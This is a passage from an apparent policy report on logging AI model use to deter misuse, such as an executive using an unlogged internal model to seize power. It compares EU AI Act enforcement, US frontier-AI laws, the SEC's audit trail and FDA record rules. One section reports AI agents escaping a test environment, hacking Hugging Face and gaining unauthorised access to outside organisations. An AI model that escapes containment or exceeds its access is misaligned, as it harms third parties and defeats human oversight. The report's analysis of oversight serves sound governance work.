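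*AI Behind Closed Doors* gives the broader reading some support. It defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. Its review of more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts in the United States and the EU found that most uses of "deploy" could cover more than public or commercial release, and that some definitions explicitly included internal use. The review describes what these texts could mean "under specific interpretations", so it doesn't show that a court would agree. The finding also has limited bearing on the EU's model rules, where the decisive phrase is "placing on the market".

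The Code of Practice goes somewhat beyond the narrow reading for companies that sign it. Signatories commit to managing risks throughout a model's life, including development before release, and to proceeding with the "use" of a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. For a model already on the market, the assessment generally covers its different versions, including those with few or no safeguards. But a company owes the EU's AI Office a full report on a model only when it places the model on the market. If it keeps the model for internal use, the report may never be due.

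If the broader reading prevailed and the Act covered internal deployment, the company would have to assess the risks of its internal model, secure the weights and report serious incidents. It would still have no express duty to record that the executive had used the model or what she had asked. The problem of unlogged use would therefore largely remain unless legislators also added a logging duty for general-purpose models.

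### Frontier AI laws in California and New York

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, addresses internal use directly. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a framework explaining, among other things, how it manages catastrophic risks from using its own models internally. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of those risks, every three months by default.

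The state could learn from such a summary that a company uses a powerful model internally and what dangers the company sees in it. The summary would not show who used the model on a given day, and SB 53 does not require a log that would. The law's definition of catastrophic risk is also a poor fit for a seizure of power. It covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, and that involve a model helping create a weapon of mass destruction, committing certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control. An executive's use of an obedient model to plan a political takeover might meet none of these conditions.

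SB 53 also protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers. This could protect engineers who report an executive's order to switch off monitoring, if they have reason to think the danger is of a kind the law covers.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, follows a similar approach. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, but it does not require them to log each use of a model by their staff.

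## What the EU AI Act can do when logs are missing

If a bank's credit-scoring system keeps no logs, companies in the supply chain may have to hold it back under the AI Act. Authorities can withdraw the system or fine those responsible, but they and the companies first have to notice that the logs are missing.

### Checks before sale

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's technical requirements, including the logging capability in Article 12. For most listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, Article 43 lets the provider do the assessment itself, so no outsider has to inspect the logging capability. Biometric systems need an outside assessor, called a notified body, unless the provider has followed the EU's technical standards. AI in regulated products goes through the assessment the product already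 requires.

After the assessment, the provider signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE marking, the label manufacturers use to declare that a product meets EU rules. The provider must also register most systems for listed uses in an EU database.

Suppose a software firm assesses its credit scorer in January 2028, finds that the logger works, and applies the CE marking. In March, a bank that bought the scorer turns the logger off. The marking and the database entry don't change. Turning off the logger might count as a substantial modification, which would require a new assessment, but nobody would ask for one without first learning that the logger was off.

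Importers and distributors come closer to being refusing parties. Under Article 23, a firm that brings a foreign provider's high-risk system into the EU must first verify that the provider has done the assessment, prepared the technical documentation, applied the CE marking and appointed a representative in the EU. If the importer has good reason to think the system breaks the rules, it must hold the system back until the provider fixes the problem. Article 24 puts a similar duty on distributors. Both duties apply before the customer receives the system, without an order from an authority.

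Importers mostly check a product's paperwork, not each use of the product. An importer with a complete file has no duty to check that logging works. A foreign company that sells access online through its own European subsidiary may have no independent importer, and when an executive uses her own company's model internally, there is no supply chain to check it.

### Taking a system or a model off the market

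Each EU country has market surveillance authorities, which police products already on sale. The European Commission's *Article 79* sets out the procedure for AI. If an authority believes a system presents a risk, it evaluates the system and orders the operator to correct any breach it finds. If the operator fails to do so, the authority can provisionally ban the system from the national market, withdraw it or recall it. Withdrawal stops further supply, while recall applies to systems that customers already have and, under the Act's definition, includes disabling them.

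A recall could therefore stop the bank's scorer from working, but it would stop every use, logged or not. If only ten of the bank's last 40,000 scores lacked log entries, an authority would probably order the bank to repair the logger rather than recall the whole system, and the ten applicants would keep their scores.

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, now also supervises most AI systems that a company builds on its own model. If the Act covers an AI company's staff chat tool at all, the AI Office is probably the authority in charge. Under the amended law, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, its officials can inspect a company's premises in the EU, but not offices elsewhere, such as in San Francisco. During an inspection, they can copy records, question staff and seal rooms. They can also bring in outside auditors and make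 a company that has broken the rules pay for the work.

The AI Office can also order a company to retain all data and documents needed to assess its compliance. This is the closest the Act comes to a power to demand logs from a particular company. Deleting the records would itself be a breach, and the order might also cover records that the company's software writes after the order arrives. But an order to "retain" records probably could not require the company to build an access log where none exists.

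The European Commission can intervene against the models themselves under Article 93 of the Act, which has been enforceable since 2 August 2026. It may ask a provider to restrict a model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it, if that is "necessary and appropriate". It may also ask for measures to reduce a risk, but only after its own evaluation of the model has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk at EU level. The AI Office can hold a structured dialogue with the provider first, and the Commission can make promises offered in that dialogue binding. A provider that ignores a request under the article risks a fine.

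Restricting a model in this way could seriously damage a company's sales. The company's own staff could still use the model, since the company can keep running it on its own servers after withdrawing it from the market. In the case that worries Forethought, a withdrawal might even make matters worse, because the executives would keep access to the model while their customers and rivals lost it.

The Act does regulate individual operations in one area. Under Article 5(3), police who want to use live facial recognition in a public place need prior authorisation from a judge or an independent authority for each use. In an emergency they may start first and apply within 24 hours, but if refused they must stop and discard what they collected. So EU legislators were willing to require permission for each use of a technology they thought dangerous enough. But the cameras do not check for authorisation,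 so they still work if an officer ignores the rule. The judge or authority can also rule on a request without proof that a log has recorded the search.

### Fines under Articles 99 and 101

Article 99 sets the maximum fines for AI systems, and Article 101 sets the maximum fines the European Commission can impose on providers of general-purpose models. Each maximum is a fixed sum or a share of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, except that Article 99 uses the lower figure for small and medium-sized companies. The table applies these limits to a firm with a turnover of €50 billion.

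| Breach | Maximum fine | For a €50 billion firm |
|---|---|---|
| Using or selling a prohibited AI system | €35 million or 7% | €3.5 billion |
| Breaking the high-risk duties, including logging | €15 million or 3% | €1.5 billion |
| Misleading an authority about an AI system | €7.5 million or 1% | €500 million |
| Breaking the rules on general-purpose models | €15 million or 3% | €1.5 billion |

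The 3% limit on fines for logging failures applies to providers that sell a high-risk system without a logger and to deployers that fail to keep the logs they control. The rules on general-purpose models don't require providers to log each use, so a missing access log is not in itself a ground for a fine. But a model provider can be fined up to 3% if it gives the Commission false information about its logs in reply to a formal request, or refuses access for an evaluation. Any fine on a model provider requires intent or negligence.

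For the AI systems it supervises, the AI Office can add a daily penalty of up to 5% of average daily turnover if a company refuses an inspection, withholds information or disobeys an order. The €50 billion firm would owe about €6.8 million a day, and the total would reach €1.5 billion after about 219 days. A daily penalty suits obligations that a company can still meet, such as switching a logger on, but it cannot recover past entries that are missing.

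For AI systems, the lower maximum fine for misleading an authority creates an incentive to forge missing logs. Suppose the firm has no logs for a high-risk system and an authority asks for them. If the firm admits this, it risks a fine of €1.5 billion. If it forges them and the authority finds out, it risks €2 billion for the two breaches together, assuming the authority can add the fines. Considering only these maximum fines, forgery is cheaper on average unless the chance of discovery is above 75%. In practice this incentive would be weaker, since authorities must take cooperation into account when they set a fine, and forgery may be a crime. A tamper-evident log with checkpoints held by an outsider would also make forgery much harder.

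The threat of fines is weaker for public bodies than for companies. Each EU country decides whether authorities can fine its public bodies, and an EU institution faces at most €750,000 for breaking the logging duties. The AI Office also can't fine a company it supervises more than five years after a breach ends.

### The first months of enforcement

No authority can fine anyone for breaching Article 12 until December 2027, so enforcement has so far concerned other parts of the Act. A ban on systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December 2026 (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026) and carries the 7% maximum fine. The Commission has been asking questions about general-purpose models.

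The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mätzler's date is probably more reliable because he represents model providers. According to Mondaq, more than 30 companies had not published detailed summaries of their training data, and the AI Office told them to provide the summaries and explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. Another set of requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The question about monitoring is the closest to access logs, but it concerns what customers do with released models.

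The first test of the Act's reach involves AI agents. In summer 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported that the EU was investigating. Constantin (2026), in *AI must remain under human direction*, relays Euronews' account that both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, and that the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

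Some lawyers argue that the Act does not apply to models still in testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who accepted that the Commission would not apply the rules during tests, but said the Act does apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. Sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* suggested that the incidents could also be treated as a failure to assess risk during internal research. They expected formal proceedings in December 2026 or January 2027. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had so far "only sent requests for information".

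The official's test would give the Commission little power over an insider. An executive can use an unreleased model to plan a takeover without the model leaving the company, and when she acts on its advice, it may look like ordinary politics. The two companies had also disclosed their own incidents, which a person hiding her misuse would not do.

The AI Office has few people to look for hidden misuse. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when its new powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the policy organisation Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The AI Office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers. This may matter more than the number of inspectors, because an engineer ordered to disable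 logging knows about the order immediately.

Its willingness to impose fines is also uncertain. The European Commission describes technical dialogue with companies as the AI Office's "first tool of choice". *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) describes a letter in which researchers and campaigners urged bolder enforcement, writing that the credibility of the whole regime "depends on penalties being used in appropriate circumstances". The EU also faces strong pressure not to fine companies. When it announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies.

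### How large a penalty would have to be

The economic theory of deterrence goes back to *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1968), which treats an offender as someone who weighs the gain from an offence against the penalty multiplied by the chance of suffering it. On this theory, a state can make up for thin policing with heavier penalties. On the railway that checks one passenger in twenty, the £80 fine is too low to outweigh the £5 fare, but a fine above £100 would be enough.

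Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compared setting safety rules in advance with liability, under which people pay for harm after they cause it. Liability works better when the people creating a risk understand it better than a regulator does, and it saves effort because courts deal only with cases where harm has occurred. Rules work better when the harm could exceed what the responsible person can pay, or when that person might escape a lawsuit.

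An AI company certainly knows more than a regulator about how its staff use its models, which favours liability over rules set in advance. But nobody could pay enough damages to make up for the loss of a democratic government, and whoever caused it may end up controlling the courts. On Shavell's reasoning, these two problems should outweigh the company's better knowledge. A logging duty is a rule set in advance, but if the only sanction is a fine after discovery, an offender can escape it in the same way she could escape a lawsuit.

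A small model shows how much depends on detection. Suppose that a person considers using a frontier model to seize power. Her attempt succeeds with probability s, and success is worth G to her. If she fails, the authorities detect the attempt with probability p and impose a personal sanction that costs her F. If she succeeds, nobody punishes her. Her expected gain is sG and her expected sanction is (1 − s)pF, so the threat deters her only if

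(1 − s)pF > sG

or, solving for the sanction,

F > sG / ((1 − s)p)

Let s be 0.1 and let G be 1,000, in arbitrary units. If the authorities detect half of all failed attempts, F must exceed 100/0.45, or about 222. If she can use the model without leaving logs, so that investigators detect only one failed attempt in ten, F must exceed 100/0.09, or about 1,111. Because this is more than G, the sanction would have to harm her more than taking power would benefit her.

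A more capable model would raise s. At even odds of success, the required sanction is 2,000 if p is 0.5 and 10,000 if p is 0.1, nine times as much as before in both cases. The law cannot raise F without limit. If the largest available sanction is 1,000, the same as the value of success, then detecting every failed attempt would not deter her at even odds.

These numbers rest on the strong assumptions that the person knows the odds, cares only about the average outcome, tries once and loses nothing by failing except F. She also has no conscience, and no later government puts her on trial. A smaller threat would deter someone who dislikes risk, and it would also deter Forethought's opportunists if they doubted their chances.

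The model also holds s fixed, although logging could reduce it. A colleague who reads the log during the attempt may be able to stop it. If this lowers s from 0.1 to 0.05 while p stays at 0.5, the required sanction falls from 222 to about 105, and the attempt is half as likely to succeed if she makes it anyway. An access log that someone reviews every day could therefore be much more useful than one that investigators open a year later.

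The €50 billion firm pays the €1.5 billion fine and its shareholders bear the loss, so the fine is not F. An executive who owned 2% of the shares would lose about €30 million, which is a lot of money but little compared with control of a state. The Act's fines therefore add little to F, nearly all of which would have to come from criminal law, in most countries from offences such as treason.

Fines may still change the company's behaviour. If neglecting logs carries a one in twenty chance of the maximum fine, the expected fine is €75 million. If keeping proper logs costs €10 million a year, a company that cares about money will keep them. That would raise p for every employee who cannot switch the logger off, but not for a chief executive who can.

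### Treating a missing log as evidence

In the model, missing logs help the offender because they make her harder to catch. A court could remove much of that advantage by drawing an adverse inference, which means counting a missing log against whoever should have kept it. This is the best reply to the claim that penalties fail when the evidence is gone, because destroying a log or never keeping one would no longer be safe.

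The EU has adopted a version of this in its revised Product Liability Directive of 2024, which covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Suppose an AI system in a medical device misreads a scan and a patient is harmed. If the patient can show that her claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it has, such as logs. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court must presume that the product was defective.

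The court must also presume a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. The directive's preamble gives the example of a product that lacks the means to log its operation when the law requires it. The manufacturer can rebut either presumption, but it has to produce the evidence. If the technical complexity of the case would make it excessively difficult for the patient to prove that the defect caused her injury, the court can presume causation too, provided she shows it is likely.

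For ordinary products this is a real incentive, and it needs no inspector because injured people and their lawyers enforce it. But it is poorly suited to a seizure of power. The directive compensates individuals for death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, not for the loss of an elected government. The defendant is also normally the manufacturer, not the person who misused the product. A proposed AI Liability Directive would have extended similar presumptions to claims against users of high-risk systems, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025.

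American courts can also draw adverse inferences. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge may tell a jury to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to a party that intended to deprive its opponent of them. The rule applies to records that a party should have preserved but lost. A chief executive who deleted an access log would risk that presumption, but one who had logging turned off before she used the model could argue that no record was ever lost. A legislature could extend the inference to legally required logs that were never kept, much as the EU directive does for products.

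Even then, a court needs an event to draw the inference about. The injured patient knows that a doctor used the device on her, but when the director in the earlier example used a model for the 101st time without a log entry, no outsider knew about it, so nobody had a reason to ask for the missing entry. A second record, such as the mail gateway's count of emails, could provide that reason. In a criminal trial, where F would mostly come from, the presumption of innocence limits how far a missing record can substitute for proof.

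When logs exist and someone reads them promptly, even a mild response can reduce repeat violations. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access to Protected Health Information* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) describes a test of this at a large American hospital. Monitoring software flagged 444 employees who had opened patient records without authorisation. The hospital emailed a warning to 219 of them but not to the other 225. Four of the warned employees (about 2%) later did it again, compared with 90 of the others (40%).

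An email is a tiny sanction, so most of the effect probably came from employees learning that someone was watching. This supports Becker's point that the chance of detection matters as well as the size of the penalty, and it suggests that monitoring can help control ordinary staff. But the hospital could send the warnings only because its software had recorded each access, and employees could not turn it off. Someone planning to seize power also has far more to gain than an employee curious about a neighbour's medical records.

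## The Consolidated Audit Trail and brokers' records

The EU's logging duties will not apply until December 2027, but US financial markets already have a very large record-keeping mandate. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal market regulator, ordered the creation of the Consolidated Audit Trail, a central database that regulators search for signs of market manipulation and insider trading. Brokers and exchanges must report almost every order for US shares and listed options to it. The database gives regulators a much better view of the market than they had before, but a trade goes through whether or not anyone reports it.

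### One order from Monday to Monday

Suppose a customer tells her broker at 10:00 on a Monday morning to buy 100 shares. The broker sends the order to an exchange, which matches it with a seller. The broker must report receiving the order and sending it on, and the exchange must report receiving and executing it. If the customer had changed or cancelled the order, the broker and the exchange would have had to report that too. All these reports are due by 8:00 on Tuesday morning.

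A subsidiary of FINRA, the body through which US brokers regulate themselves under SEC supervision, then links the reports. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) calls this a "daisy chain approach". For example, the broker records an order as A1 and sends it to the exchange under the label R7. The exchange receives R7 and records it as X3. Because both have reported R7, the subsidiary can connect A1 to X3 and give the whole chain a single number. Regulators can then follow the order from the customer's instruction to the purchase.

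The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan* (2026) sets out the timetable for checking the data. The processor was originally supposed to validate the reports and notify firms of errors by noon on Tuesday, although the SEC has since relaxed some of the processor's deadlines. Firms have until Thursday morning to send corrections, and regulators get the final linked version at 8:00 the following Monday. US share trades settle after one business day, so by then the customer has owned her shares for six days.

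### Wrong reports and missing reports

If the broker forgets to report sending the order on, the exchange's report of R7 has no matching report, and the processor can flag the gap. This works because both firms record the same event, and neither controls the other's record.

The comparison does not help with events that only one firm knows about. Suppose a customer telephones her broker at 9:50 with an order, and the broker buys shares for itself before entering hers at 10:00. This is front-running, which is illegal because the broker profits from knowing what its customer is about to do. If the broker falsely reports that it received the order at 10:00, its report will still match the exchange's. Regulators may still notice if the broker repeatedly buys just before its customers, because the database also includes the broker's own trades. The SEC has cited data from the trail in the prosecution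 of an alleged $47 million front-running scheme, according to CNA's *Wall Street regulator proposes to take control of market surveillance tool*.

An executive's use of her own company's model is more like the telephone call than the share purchase. If the company runs the model on its own servers, no other firm has a record of the request. If it rents the servers, the cloud provider may be able to see that someone used them, but probably not what she asked.

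The official error rate is also a poor measure of missing reports. Rule 613, the SEC rule that created the trail, defines the error rate as the percentage of collected events whose reports do not fully and accurately reflect what happened. The plan for the trail set an initial ceiling of 5%. If a broker handles 1,000 events, reports 900 of them and gets nine wrong, its error rate is 1%, even though 109 events are missing from the database or recorded incorrectly. FINRA separately tracks late reports and broken links, which would expose some of the 100 missing events.

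A broker that reports badly risks a fine but can generally keep trading. In July 2024 FINRA fined Citadel Securities, one of the largest US trading firms, $1 million for inaccurate reports on about 42 billion order events. Citadel Securities settled without admitting or denying the findings. The fine was less than a hundredth of a cent per event, which would hardly persuade a firm to report properly if doing so cost much. The pressure to report accurately probably comes mostly from FINRA's routine supervision and from brokers knowing that another firm has reported the same order.

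### The market access rule

US brokers have to block some orders in advance. The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in 2010, when some brokers were letting clients send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name with no checks. The rule requires automated controls that reject an order before it reaches the exchange if it would exceed a credit or capital limit or looks like a mistake. If a client has used $950,000 of a $1 million limit, the software rejects an order for another $100,000.

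The broker meets the five conditions for a refusing party fairly well. Most clients can reach an exchange only through a broker, whose software checks each order first, and rejecting an order costs the broker little. The broker must also generally keep direct and exclusive control of these checks, so a client cannot switch them off. But the broker is not independent when it is the firm being checked.

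On 1 August 2012, a faulty software update caused the system at Knight Capital, a large trading firm, to send more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight lost over $460 million. It had controls elsewhere in its systems, but none that could stop the faulty orders at the last point before they left the firm. The SEC later fined Knight $12 million in the first case under the market access rule.

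The market access rule requires brokers to check credit and obvious errors, but not whether anyone has recorded the order. It also requires them to block orders that fail any regulatory requirement that applies before order entry. Reporting to the audit trail isn't such a requirement, because the report is due the next day. A regulator could in principle make exchanges require a log receipt with each order, much as European rules stop firms from trading for some clients who lack an identifier.

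The main objection to requiring a receipt each time is speed. According to the SEC, the US options markets alone published a median of about 244 billion quotes a day by March 2025. That is more than ten million for every second of the normal trading session, and waiting for a receipt each time would be very disruptive. The staff of an AI company make far fewer requests, and a model often takes seconds to answer one, so waiting for receipts would delay them much less.

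### Twelve years to build one trail

For decades, the SEC investigated suspicious trading by sending brokers questionnaires, known as "blue sheets" after their colour. It moved them to an electronic format in the late 1980s and still uses the system. Continuous audit trails came later, through settlements with the SEC. A 1996 order required FINRA's predecessor to build one for Nasdaq shares, and a 2000 order required a group of options exchanges to build another.

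Neither trail covered the whole market. To follow an order from one exchange to another, investigators had to merge records that were in different formats and sometimes shared no identifier. The flash crash of May 2010, when US share indices briefly lost nearly $1 trillion in value, made a single trail more urgent. In July 2012 the SEC adopted Rule 613, which required the exchanges and FINRA to build one together. The SEC approved their plan in November 2016, and on 15 July 2024 they reported that the system was fully implemented.

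The Consolidated Audit Trail took 12 years, even though the industry already had partial audit trails to build on and the SEC had clear legal authority over every firm involved. FINRA kept its older trail running until September 2021, when it was satisfied that the new one was accurate enough to replace it.

### Rising costs and a shrinking mandate

In 2016 the SEC estimated that the Consolidated Audit Trail would cost about $55.8 million a year to run. The initial 2025 budget was more than $248 million. The plan had anticipated about 14.6 trillion records a year, but the trail collected 154 trillion events in 2024. Its cloud computing fees that year were $135 million, or about 88 cents per million events, down from $1.25 in 2022. The volume of records made the system expensive even though each one cost very little.

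The exchanges and FINRA jointly own the trail and control its budget, but brokers pay much of the cost. In July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the SEC's funding arrangement. According to *A CAT-astrophic Funding Model?* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Katten, the court did so because the arrangement let the owners pass all their costs to brokers while keeping control of spending, and because the SEC had relied on an outdated economic analysis. In March 2026 the SEC approved a new arrangement under which the exchanges and FINRA together, the buyers' brokers, and the sellers' brokers pay a third of the fees each. The brokers' fees end in March 2028, and the new arrangement also faces a legal challenge.

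The SEC removed personal data from the trail in stages. In 2020 it stopped requiring social security numbers, dates of birth and account numbers. In February 2025 it dropped the names, addresses and birth years of US individuals, and in January 2026 it extended the change to other customers and allowed the trail's owners to delete the data they had already collected. Each customer still has an anonymous code, so regulators can follow one person's trades across several brokers without knowing who the person is.

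The SEC also reduced how long the trail keeps data and the work done to link it. Brady (2025) reports in *Declawing The CAT* that a September 2025 order allowed the processor to delete data after five years instead of six. A broader set of cuts in March 2026 shortened the period to three years. According to Mondaq's *The CAT's New Diet*, the change to three years was part of the largest single saving, estimated at $23.5 million to $32 million a year.

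Another of the March cuts ended the routine reprocessing of reports that arrive after the processor has assembled an order's final history. Regulators can still find the late reports, but may have to do more work to fit them into the history. They must also request a linked version if they want one before the final version. The trail's owners had wanted to let only senior SEC officers make such requests, but the SEC allowed all its authorised staff and the exchanges' regulatory staff to make them.

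Newsfile's *SEC Approves Amendment to NMS Plan to Further Reduce the Costs* (2026), an SEC press release, puts the savings from the March cuts at $50 million to $70 million a year compared with the 2025 budget. The September order had already made most of those savings possible, so the March cuts added only about $19 million to $24 million.

In April 2026 the SEC issued a concept release asking the public whether it should abolish the Consolidated Audit Trail, and whether both the sender and the receiver of an order should have to report it. Some trading firms want to drop reports that duplicate what exchanges already file. Dropping them would save money, but it would also remove the comparison that exposes a missing report.

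### Privacy against surveillance

Critics object on privacy grounds that the government should not collect everyone's trades before it suspects anyone of wrongdoing. The American Securities Association, a trade group, argues that the earlier collection of personal data violated the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches. Before Paul Atkins became chairman of the SEC in 2025, he criticised the trail as a step into "mass surveillance", according to the trade publication GRIP. The SEC asked what controls could stop its own staff from using the trail to target people out of "personal, competitive, or political animus". A log of who uses a powerful AI model could be misused in the same way, especially if it recorded what journalists or opposition politicians had asked.

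The cuts do slow regulators' work. To learn who is behind an anonymous code, they must ask the broker, which normally has ten business days to answer through the electronic blue sheets. The blue sheets list only completed trades, but some manipulation, such as spoofing, relies on orders that a trader places to mislead others and then cancels. Only the audit trail shows these orders across the whole market.

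Removing names from the central database still leaves some privacy risk. One commenter told the SEC that a single response to a blue-sheet request could contain tens or hundreds of thousands of unencrypted Social Security numbers. If regulators make more of these requests because the trail lacks names, some of the risk moves from the database to the responses.

On balance, removing names seems defensible, because regulators can still find a suspicious pattern and then ask for the name. The shorter retention period is harder to justify. The SEC generally has five years to seek a civil penalty, so it may discover a scheme in the fourth year and find the full order history gone. Brokers also have to keep many of their own order records for only three years.

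Anonymous codes might also suit an access log at an AI company, since they would let outsiders look for suspicious patterns without seeing employees' names. But the broker who holds a customer's name is usually a separate firm from the customer, whereas an AI company would normally hold the names of its own employees. It might not want to reveal which code belonged to its chief executive, so an outsider would need to hold the list of names too.

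### The proposal of November 2026

The SEC decided to keep the trail. Newsfile's *SEC Issues Proposal to Restructure the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026) announced on 20 November that the SEC proposed to repeal Rule 613 and take direct control of the trail. Under a new Rule 17a-26, exchanges and brokers would report substantially the same information as now to the SEC or a contractor, and the SEC would pay for the system with money from Congress. *Project 2025*, a conservative policy programme to which Atkins contributed, had called for eliminating the trail.

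Brokers had asked for this change. In *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, their trade association, SIFMA, blamed the existing structure for insular decisions and cost overruns. FINRA complained that four groups of affiliated exchanges held 21 of the 27 votes on the trail's governing committee. Brokers will probably still bear much of the cost, because the SEC recovers its budget through fees on the exchanges and FINRA, which usually pass them on.

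Katten's *Letting the CAT in* describes a less prominent part of the proposal, which would replace the numerical compliance thresholds with a duty to correct errors and to have written policies for doing so. Firms would review those policies at least once a year. A firm could have excellent policies and still have poor data, so the effect would depend largely on whether the SEC kept measuring error rates and acting on them.

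The proposal would make the record more independent of the exchanges, which currently own a database that covers their own conduct. It would also concentrate the record in the government's hands, which would not reassure people who fear political misuse. Accounting Today's *SEC weighs direct funding of consolidated audit trail* reported in August that the changes were unlikely before late 2027.

### Fines for messages that brokers did not keep

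Brokers must also keep their business communications, generally for three years, under the SEC's Rule 17a-4. They can store them in a form that nobody can overwrite or, since 2023, in a system that records every change and deletion and who made it. The second option is effectively a tamper-evident log. Neither option captures a message that a banker sends on WhatsApp from a personal phone, because the message never enters the archive, just as the director's 101st use of the model never enters the log.

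Such messages led to one of the largest campaigns of record-keeping fines in US history. In December 2021 JPMorgan's brokerage arm agreed to pay $125 million to the SEC and $75 million to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives. The firm admitted that employees had discussed business on personal phones for years, and that managers responsible for enforcing the rule had done so too. In September 2022 the SEC fined 16 firms more than $1.1 billion combined. By September 2024 it had charged more than 100 firms and imposed over $2 billion in penalties, and the derivatives regulator had added more than $1 billion. Twelve more firms agreed to pay the SEC about $63 million in January 2025.

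The largest banks could afford these fines. JPMorgan paid $200 million, roughly a day and a half of its 2021 profit of about $48 billion.

Some of the firms had been fined before. In December 2002 the SEC and two industry regulators fined five brokers $1.65 million each for failing to keep emails. Three of them, Deutsche Bank, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, each paid the SEC $125 million in the 2022 round, about 76 times the 2002 fine. Citigroup, which had owned a fourth, Salomon Smith Barney, paid the same amount.

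The first fines, in 2002, concerned emails on the banks' own systems, which banks afterwards learned to archive, so the comparison doesn't show that those fines achieved nothing. Twenty years later the unrecorded conversations were on phones that the banks did not control. Some employees may have moved there to avoid the archive, though many probably did so because their clients preferred to text. Either way, regulators learned little about other channels from better email records.

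There are some signs that the recent fines changed behaviour. Banks bought software that archives text messages and WhatsApp chats, and Morgan Stanley reportedly docked some employees' pay, in some cases by $1 million or more. The pay cuts moved part of the penalty from shareholders to the employees who had sent the messages. In September 2024 the SEC imposed no fine on Qatalyst Partners, a small investment bank that had reported and fixed its own violations, which gave other firms a reason to come forward.

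There appears to be no public measure of how many business messages still go unrecorded. The number of firms fined each year doesn't provide one, because it depends on how hard the SEC looks, and settlements often concern conduct from several years earlier. In 2024, two SEC commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, urged the agency to rethink its enforcement campaign, arguing that even firms that tried hard could not comply perfectly.

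A bank cannot easily block messages on a phone it doesn't own, so it has to rely on training, spot checks and the threat of lost pay. These measures depend on managers being willing to ask about their colleagues' phones, but at JPMorgan some managers had been sending the messages themselves.

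## Electronic records under the US Food and Drug Administration

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves new medicines for sale in the United States and inspects the factories that make them. For both, it relies heavily on records that the makers write themselves. If it stops trusting a company's records, it can refuse to approve the company's next drug or stop its existing ones at the border. A drug maker with bad records can therefore lose access to its customers, while a broker that reports badly to the Consolidated Audit Trail usually pays a fine and keeps trading.

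### When an electronic record counts

In 1997 the FDA issued 21 CFR Part 11 ("Part 11"), a regulation that sets the criteria for accepting electronic records in place of paper. The eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, has the current text in *Part 11—Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (1997).

Under Part 11, only authorised people may use the record-keeping system. The software must keep an audit trail that logs the date and time whenever someone creates, changes or deletes a record. A change must not hide the earlier entry, and the company must keep the trail for at least as long as the record it describes. An electronic signature must show the signer's name, the time, and what the signature means, such as review or approval. Each signature belongs to one person, and it should take at least two people working together to misuse it.

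Suppose a chemist tests a batch for an impurity that must not exceed 0.10%. Her first result is 0.12%. She changes the settings, reprocesses the data and gets 0.08%. Part 11 does not forbid this, but the new figure may not overwrite the old one, and the audit trail has to show when she made the change.

Laws and regulations outside Part 11 determine which tests she must run and which results she must record. The FDA calls these predicate rules. For finished medicines, the manufacturing rules require companies to document certain work as they do it and to keep "complete data derived from all tests". According to FDA's *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018), a company that rejects the 0.12% result as a laboratory error must still keep it, along with a scientific justification for rejecting it. A drug made in breach of the manufacturing rules is legally "adulterated", even if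 the drug itself is fine.

The predicate rules require complete records, but an audit trail, like any other log, cannot prove that the records are complete. If a chemist runs a trial test on a machine outside the system and throws away the result, the audit trail will show no sign of it.

Part 11 also leaves the company in control of the system. *Data Integrity and Compliance With CGMP* (2016), FDA's draft of the later guidance, suggested that the administrator who can alter files and settings should be independent of the people responsible for the records. That would make it harder for the chemist to delete her result. But the administrator works for the same company, so this separation offers less protection if managers want the result deleted.

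### The audit-trail rule after 2003

Enforcement discretion is a regulator's decision not to enforce a rule that remains in force. The FDA announced such a decision in FDA's *Part 11, Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (2003), after meetings with an industry coalition and others. It acknowledged concerns that broad readings of Part 11 would raise costs and discourage new technology without much benefit to public health. It planned to re-examine the regulation, and in the meantime it would not enforce the requirements on four subjects:

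- audit trails
- validation, which means showing that the software does what it should
- record retention
- copies of records for inspectors

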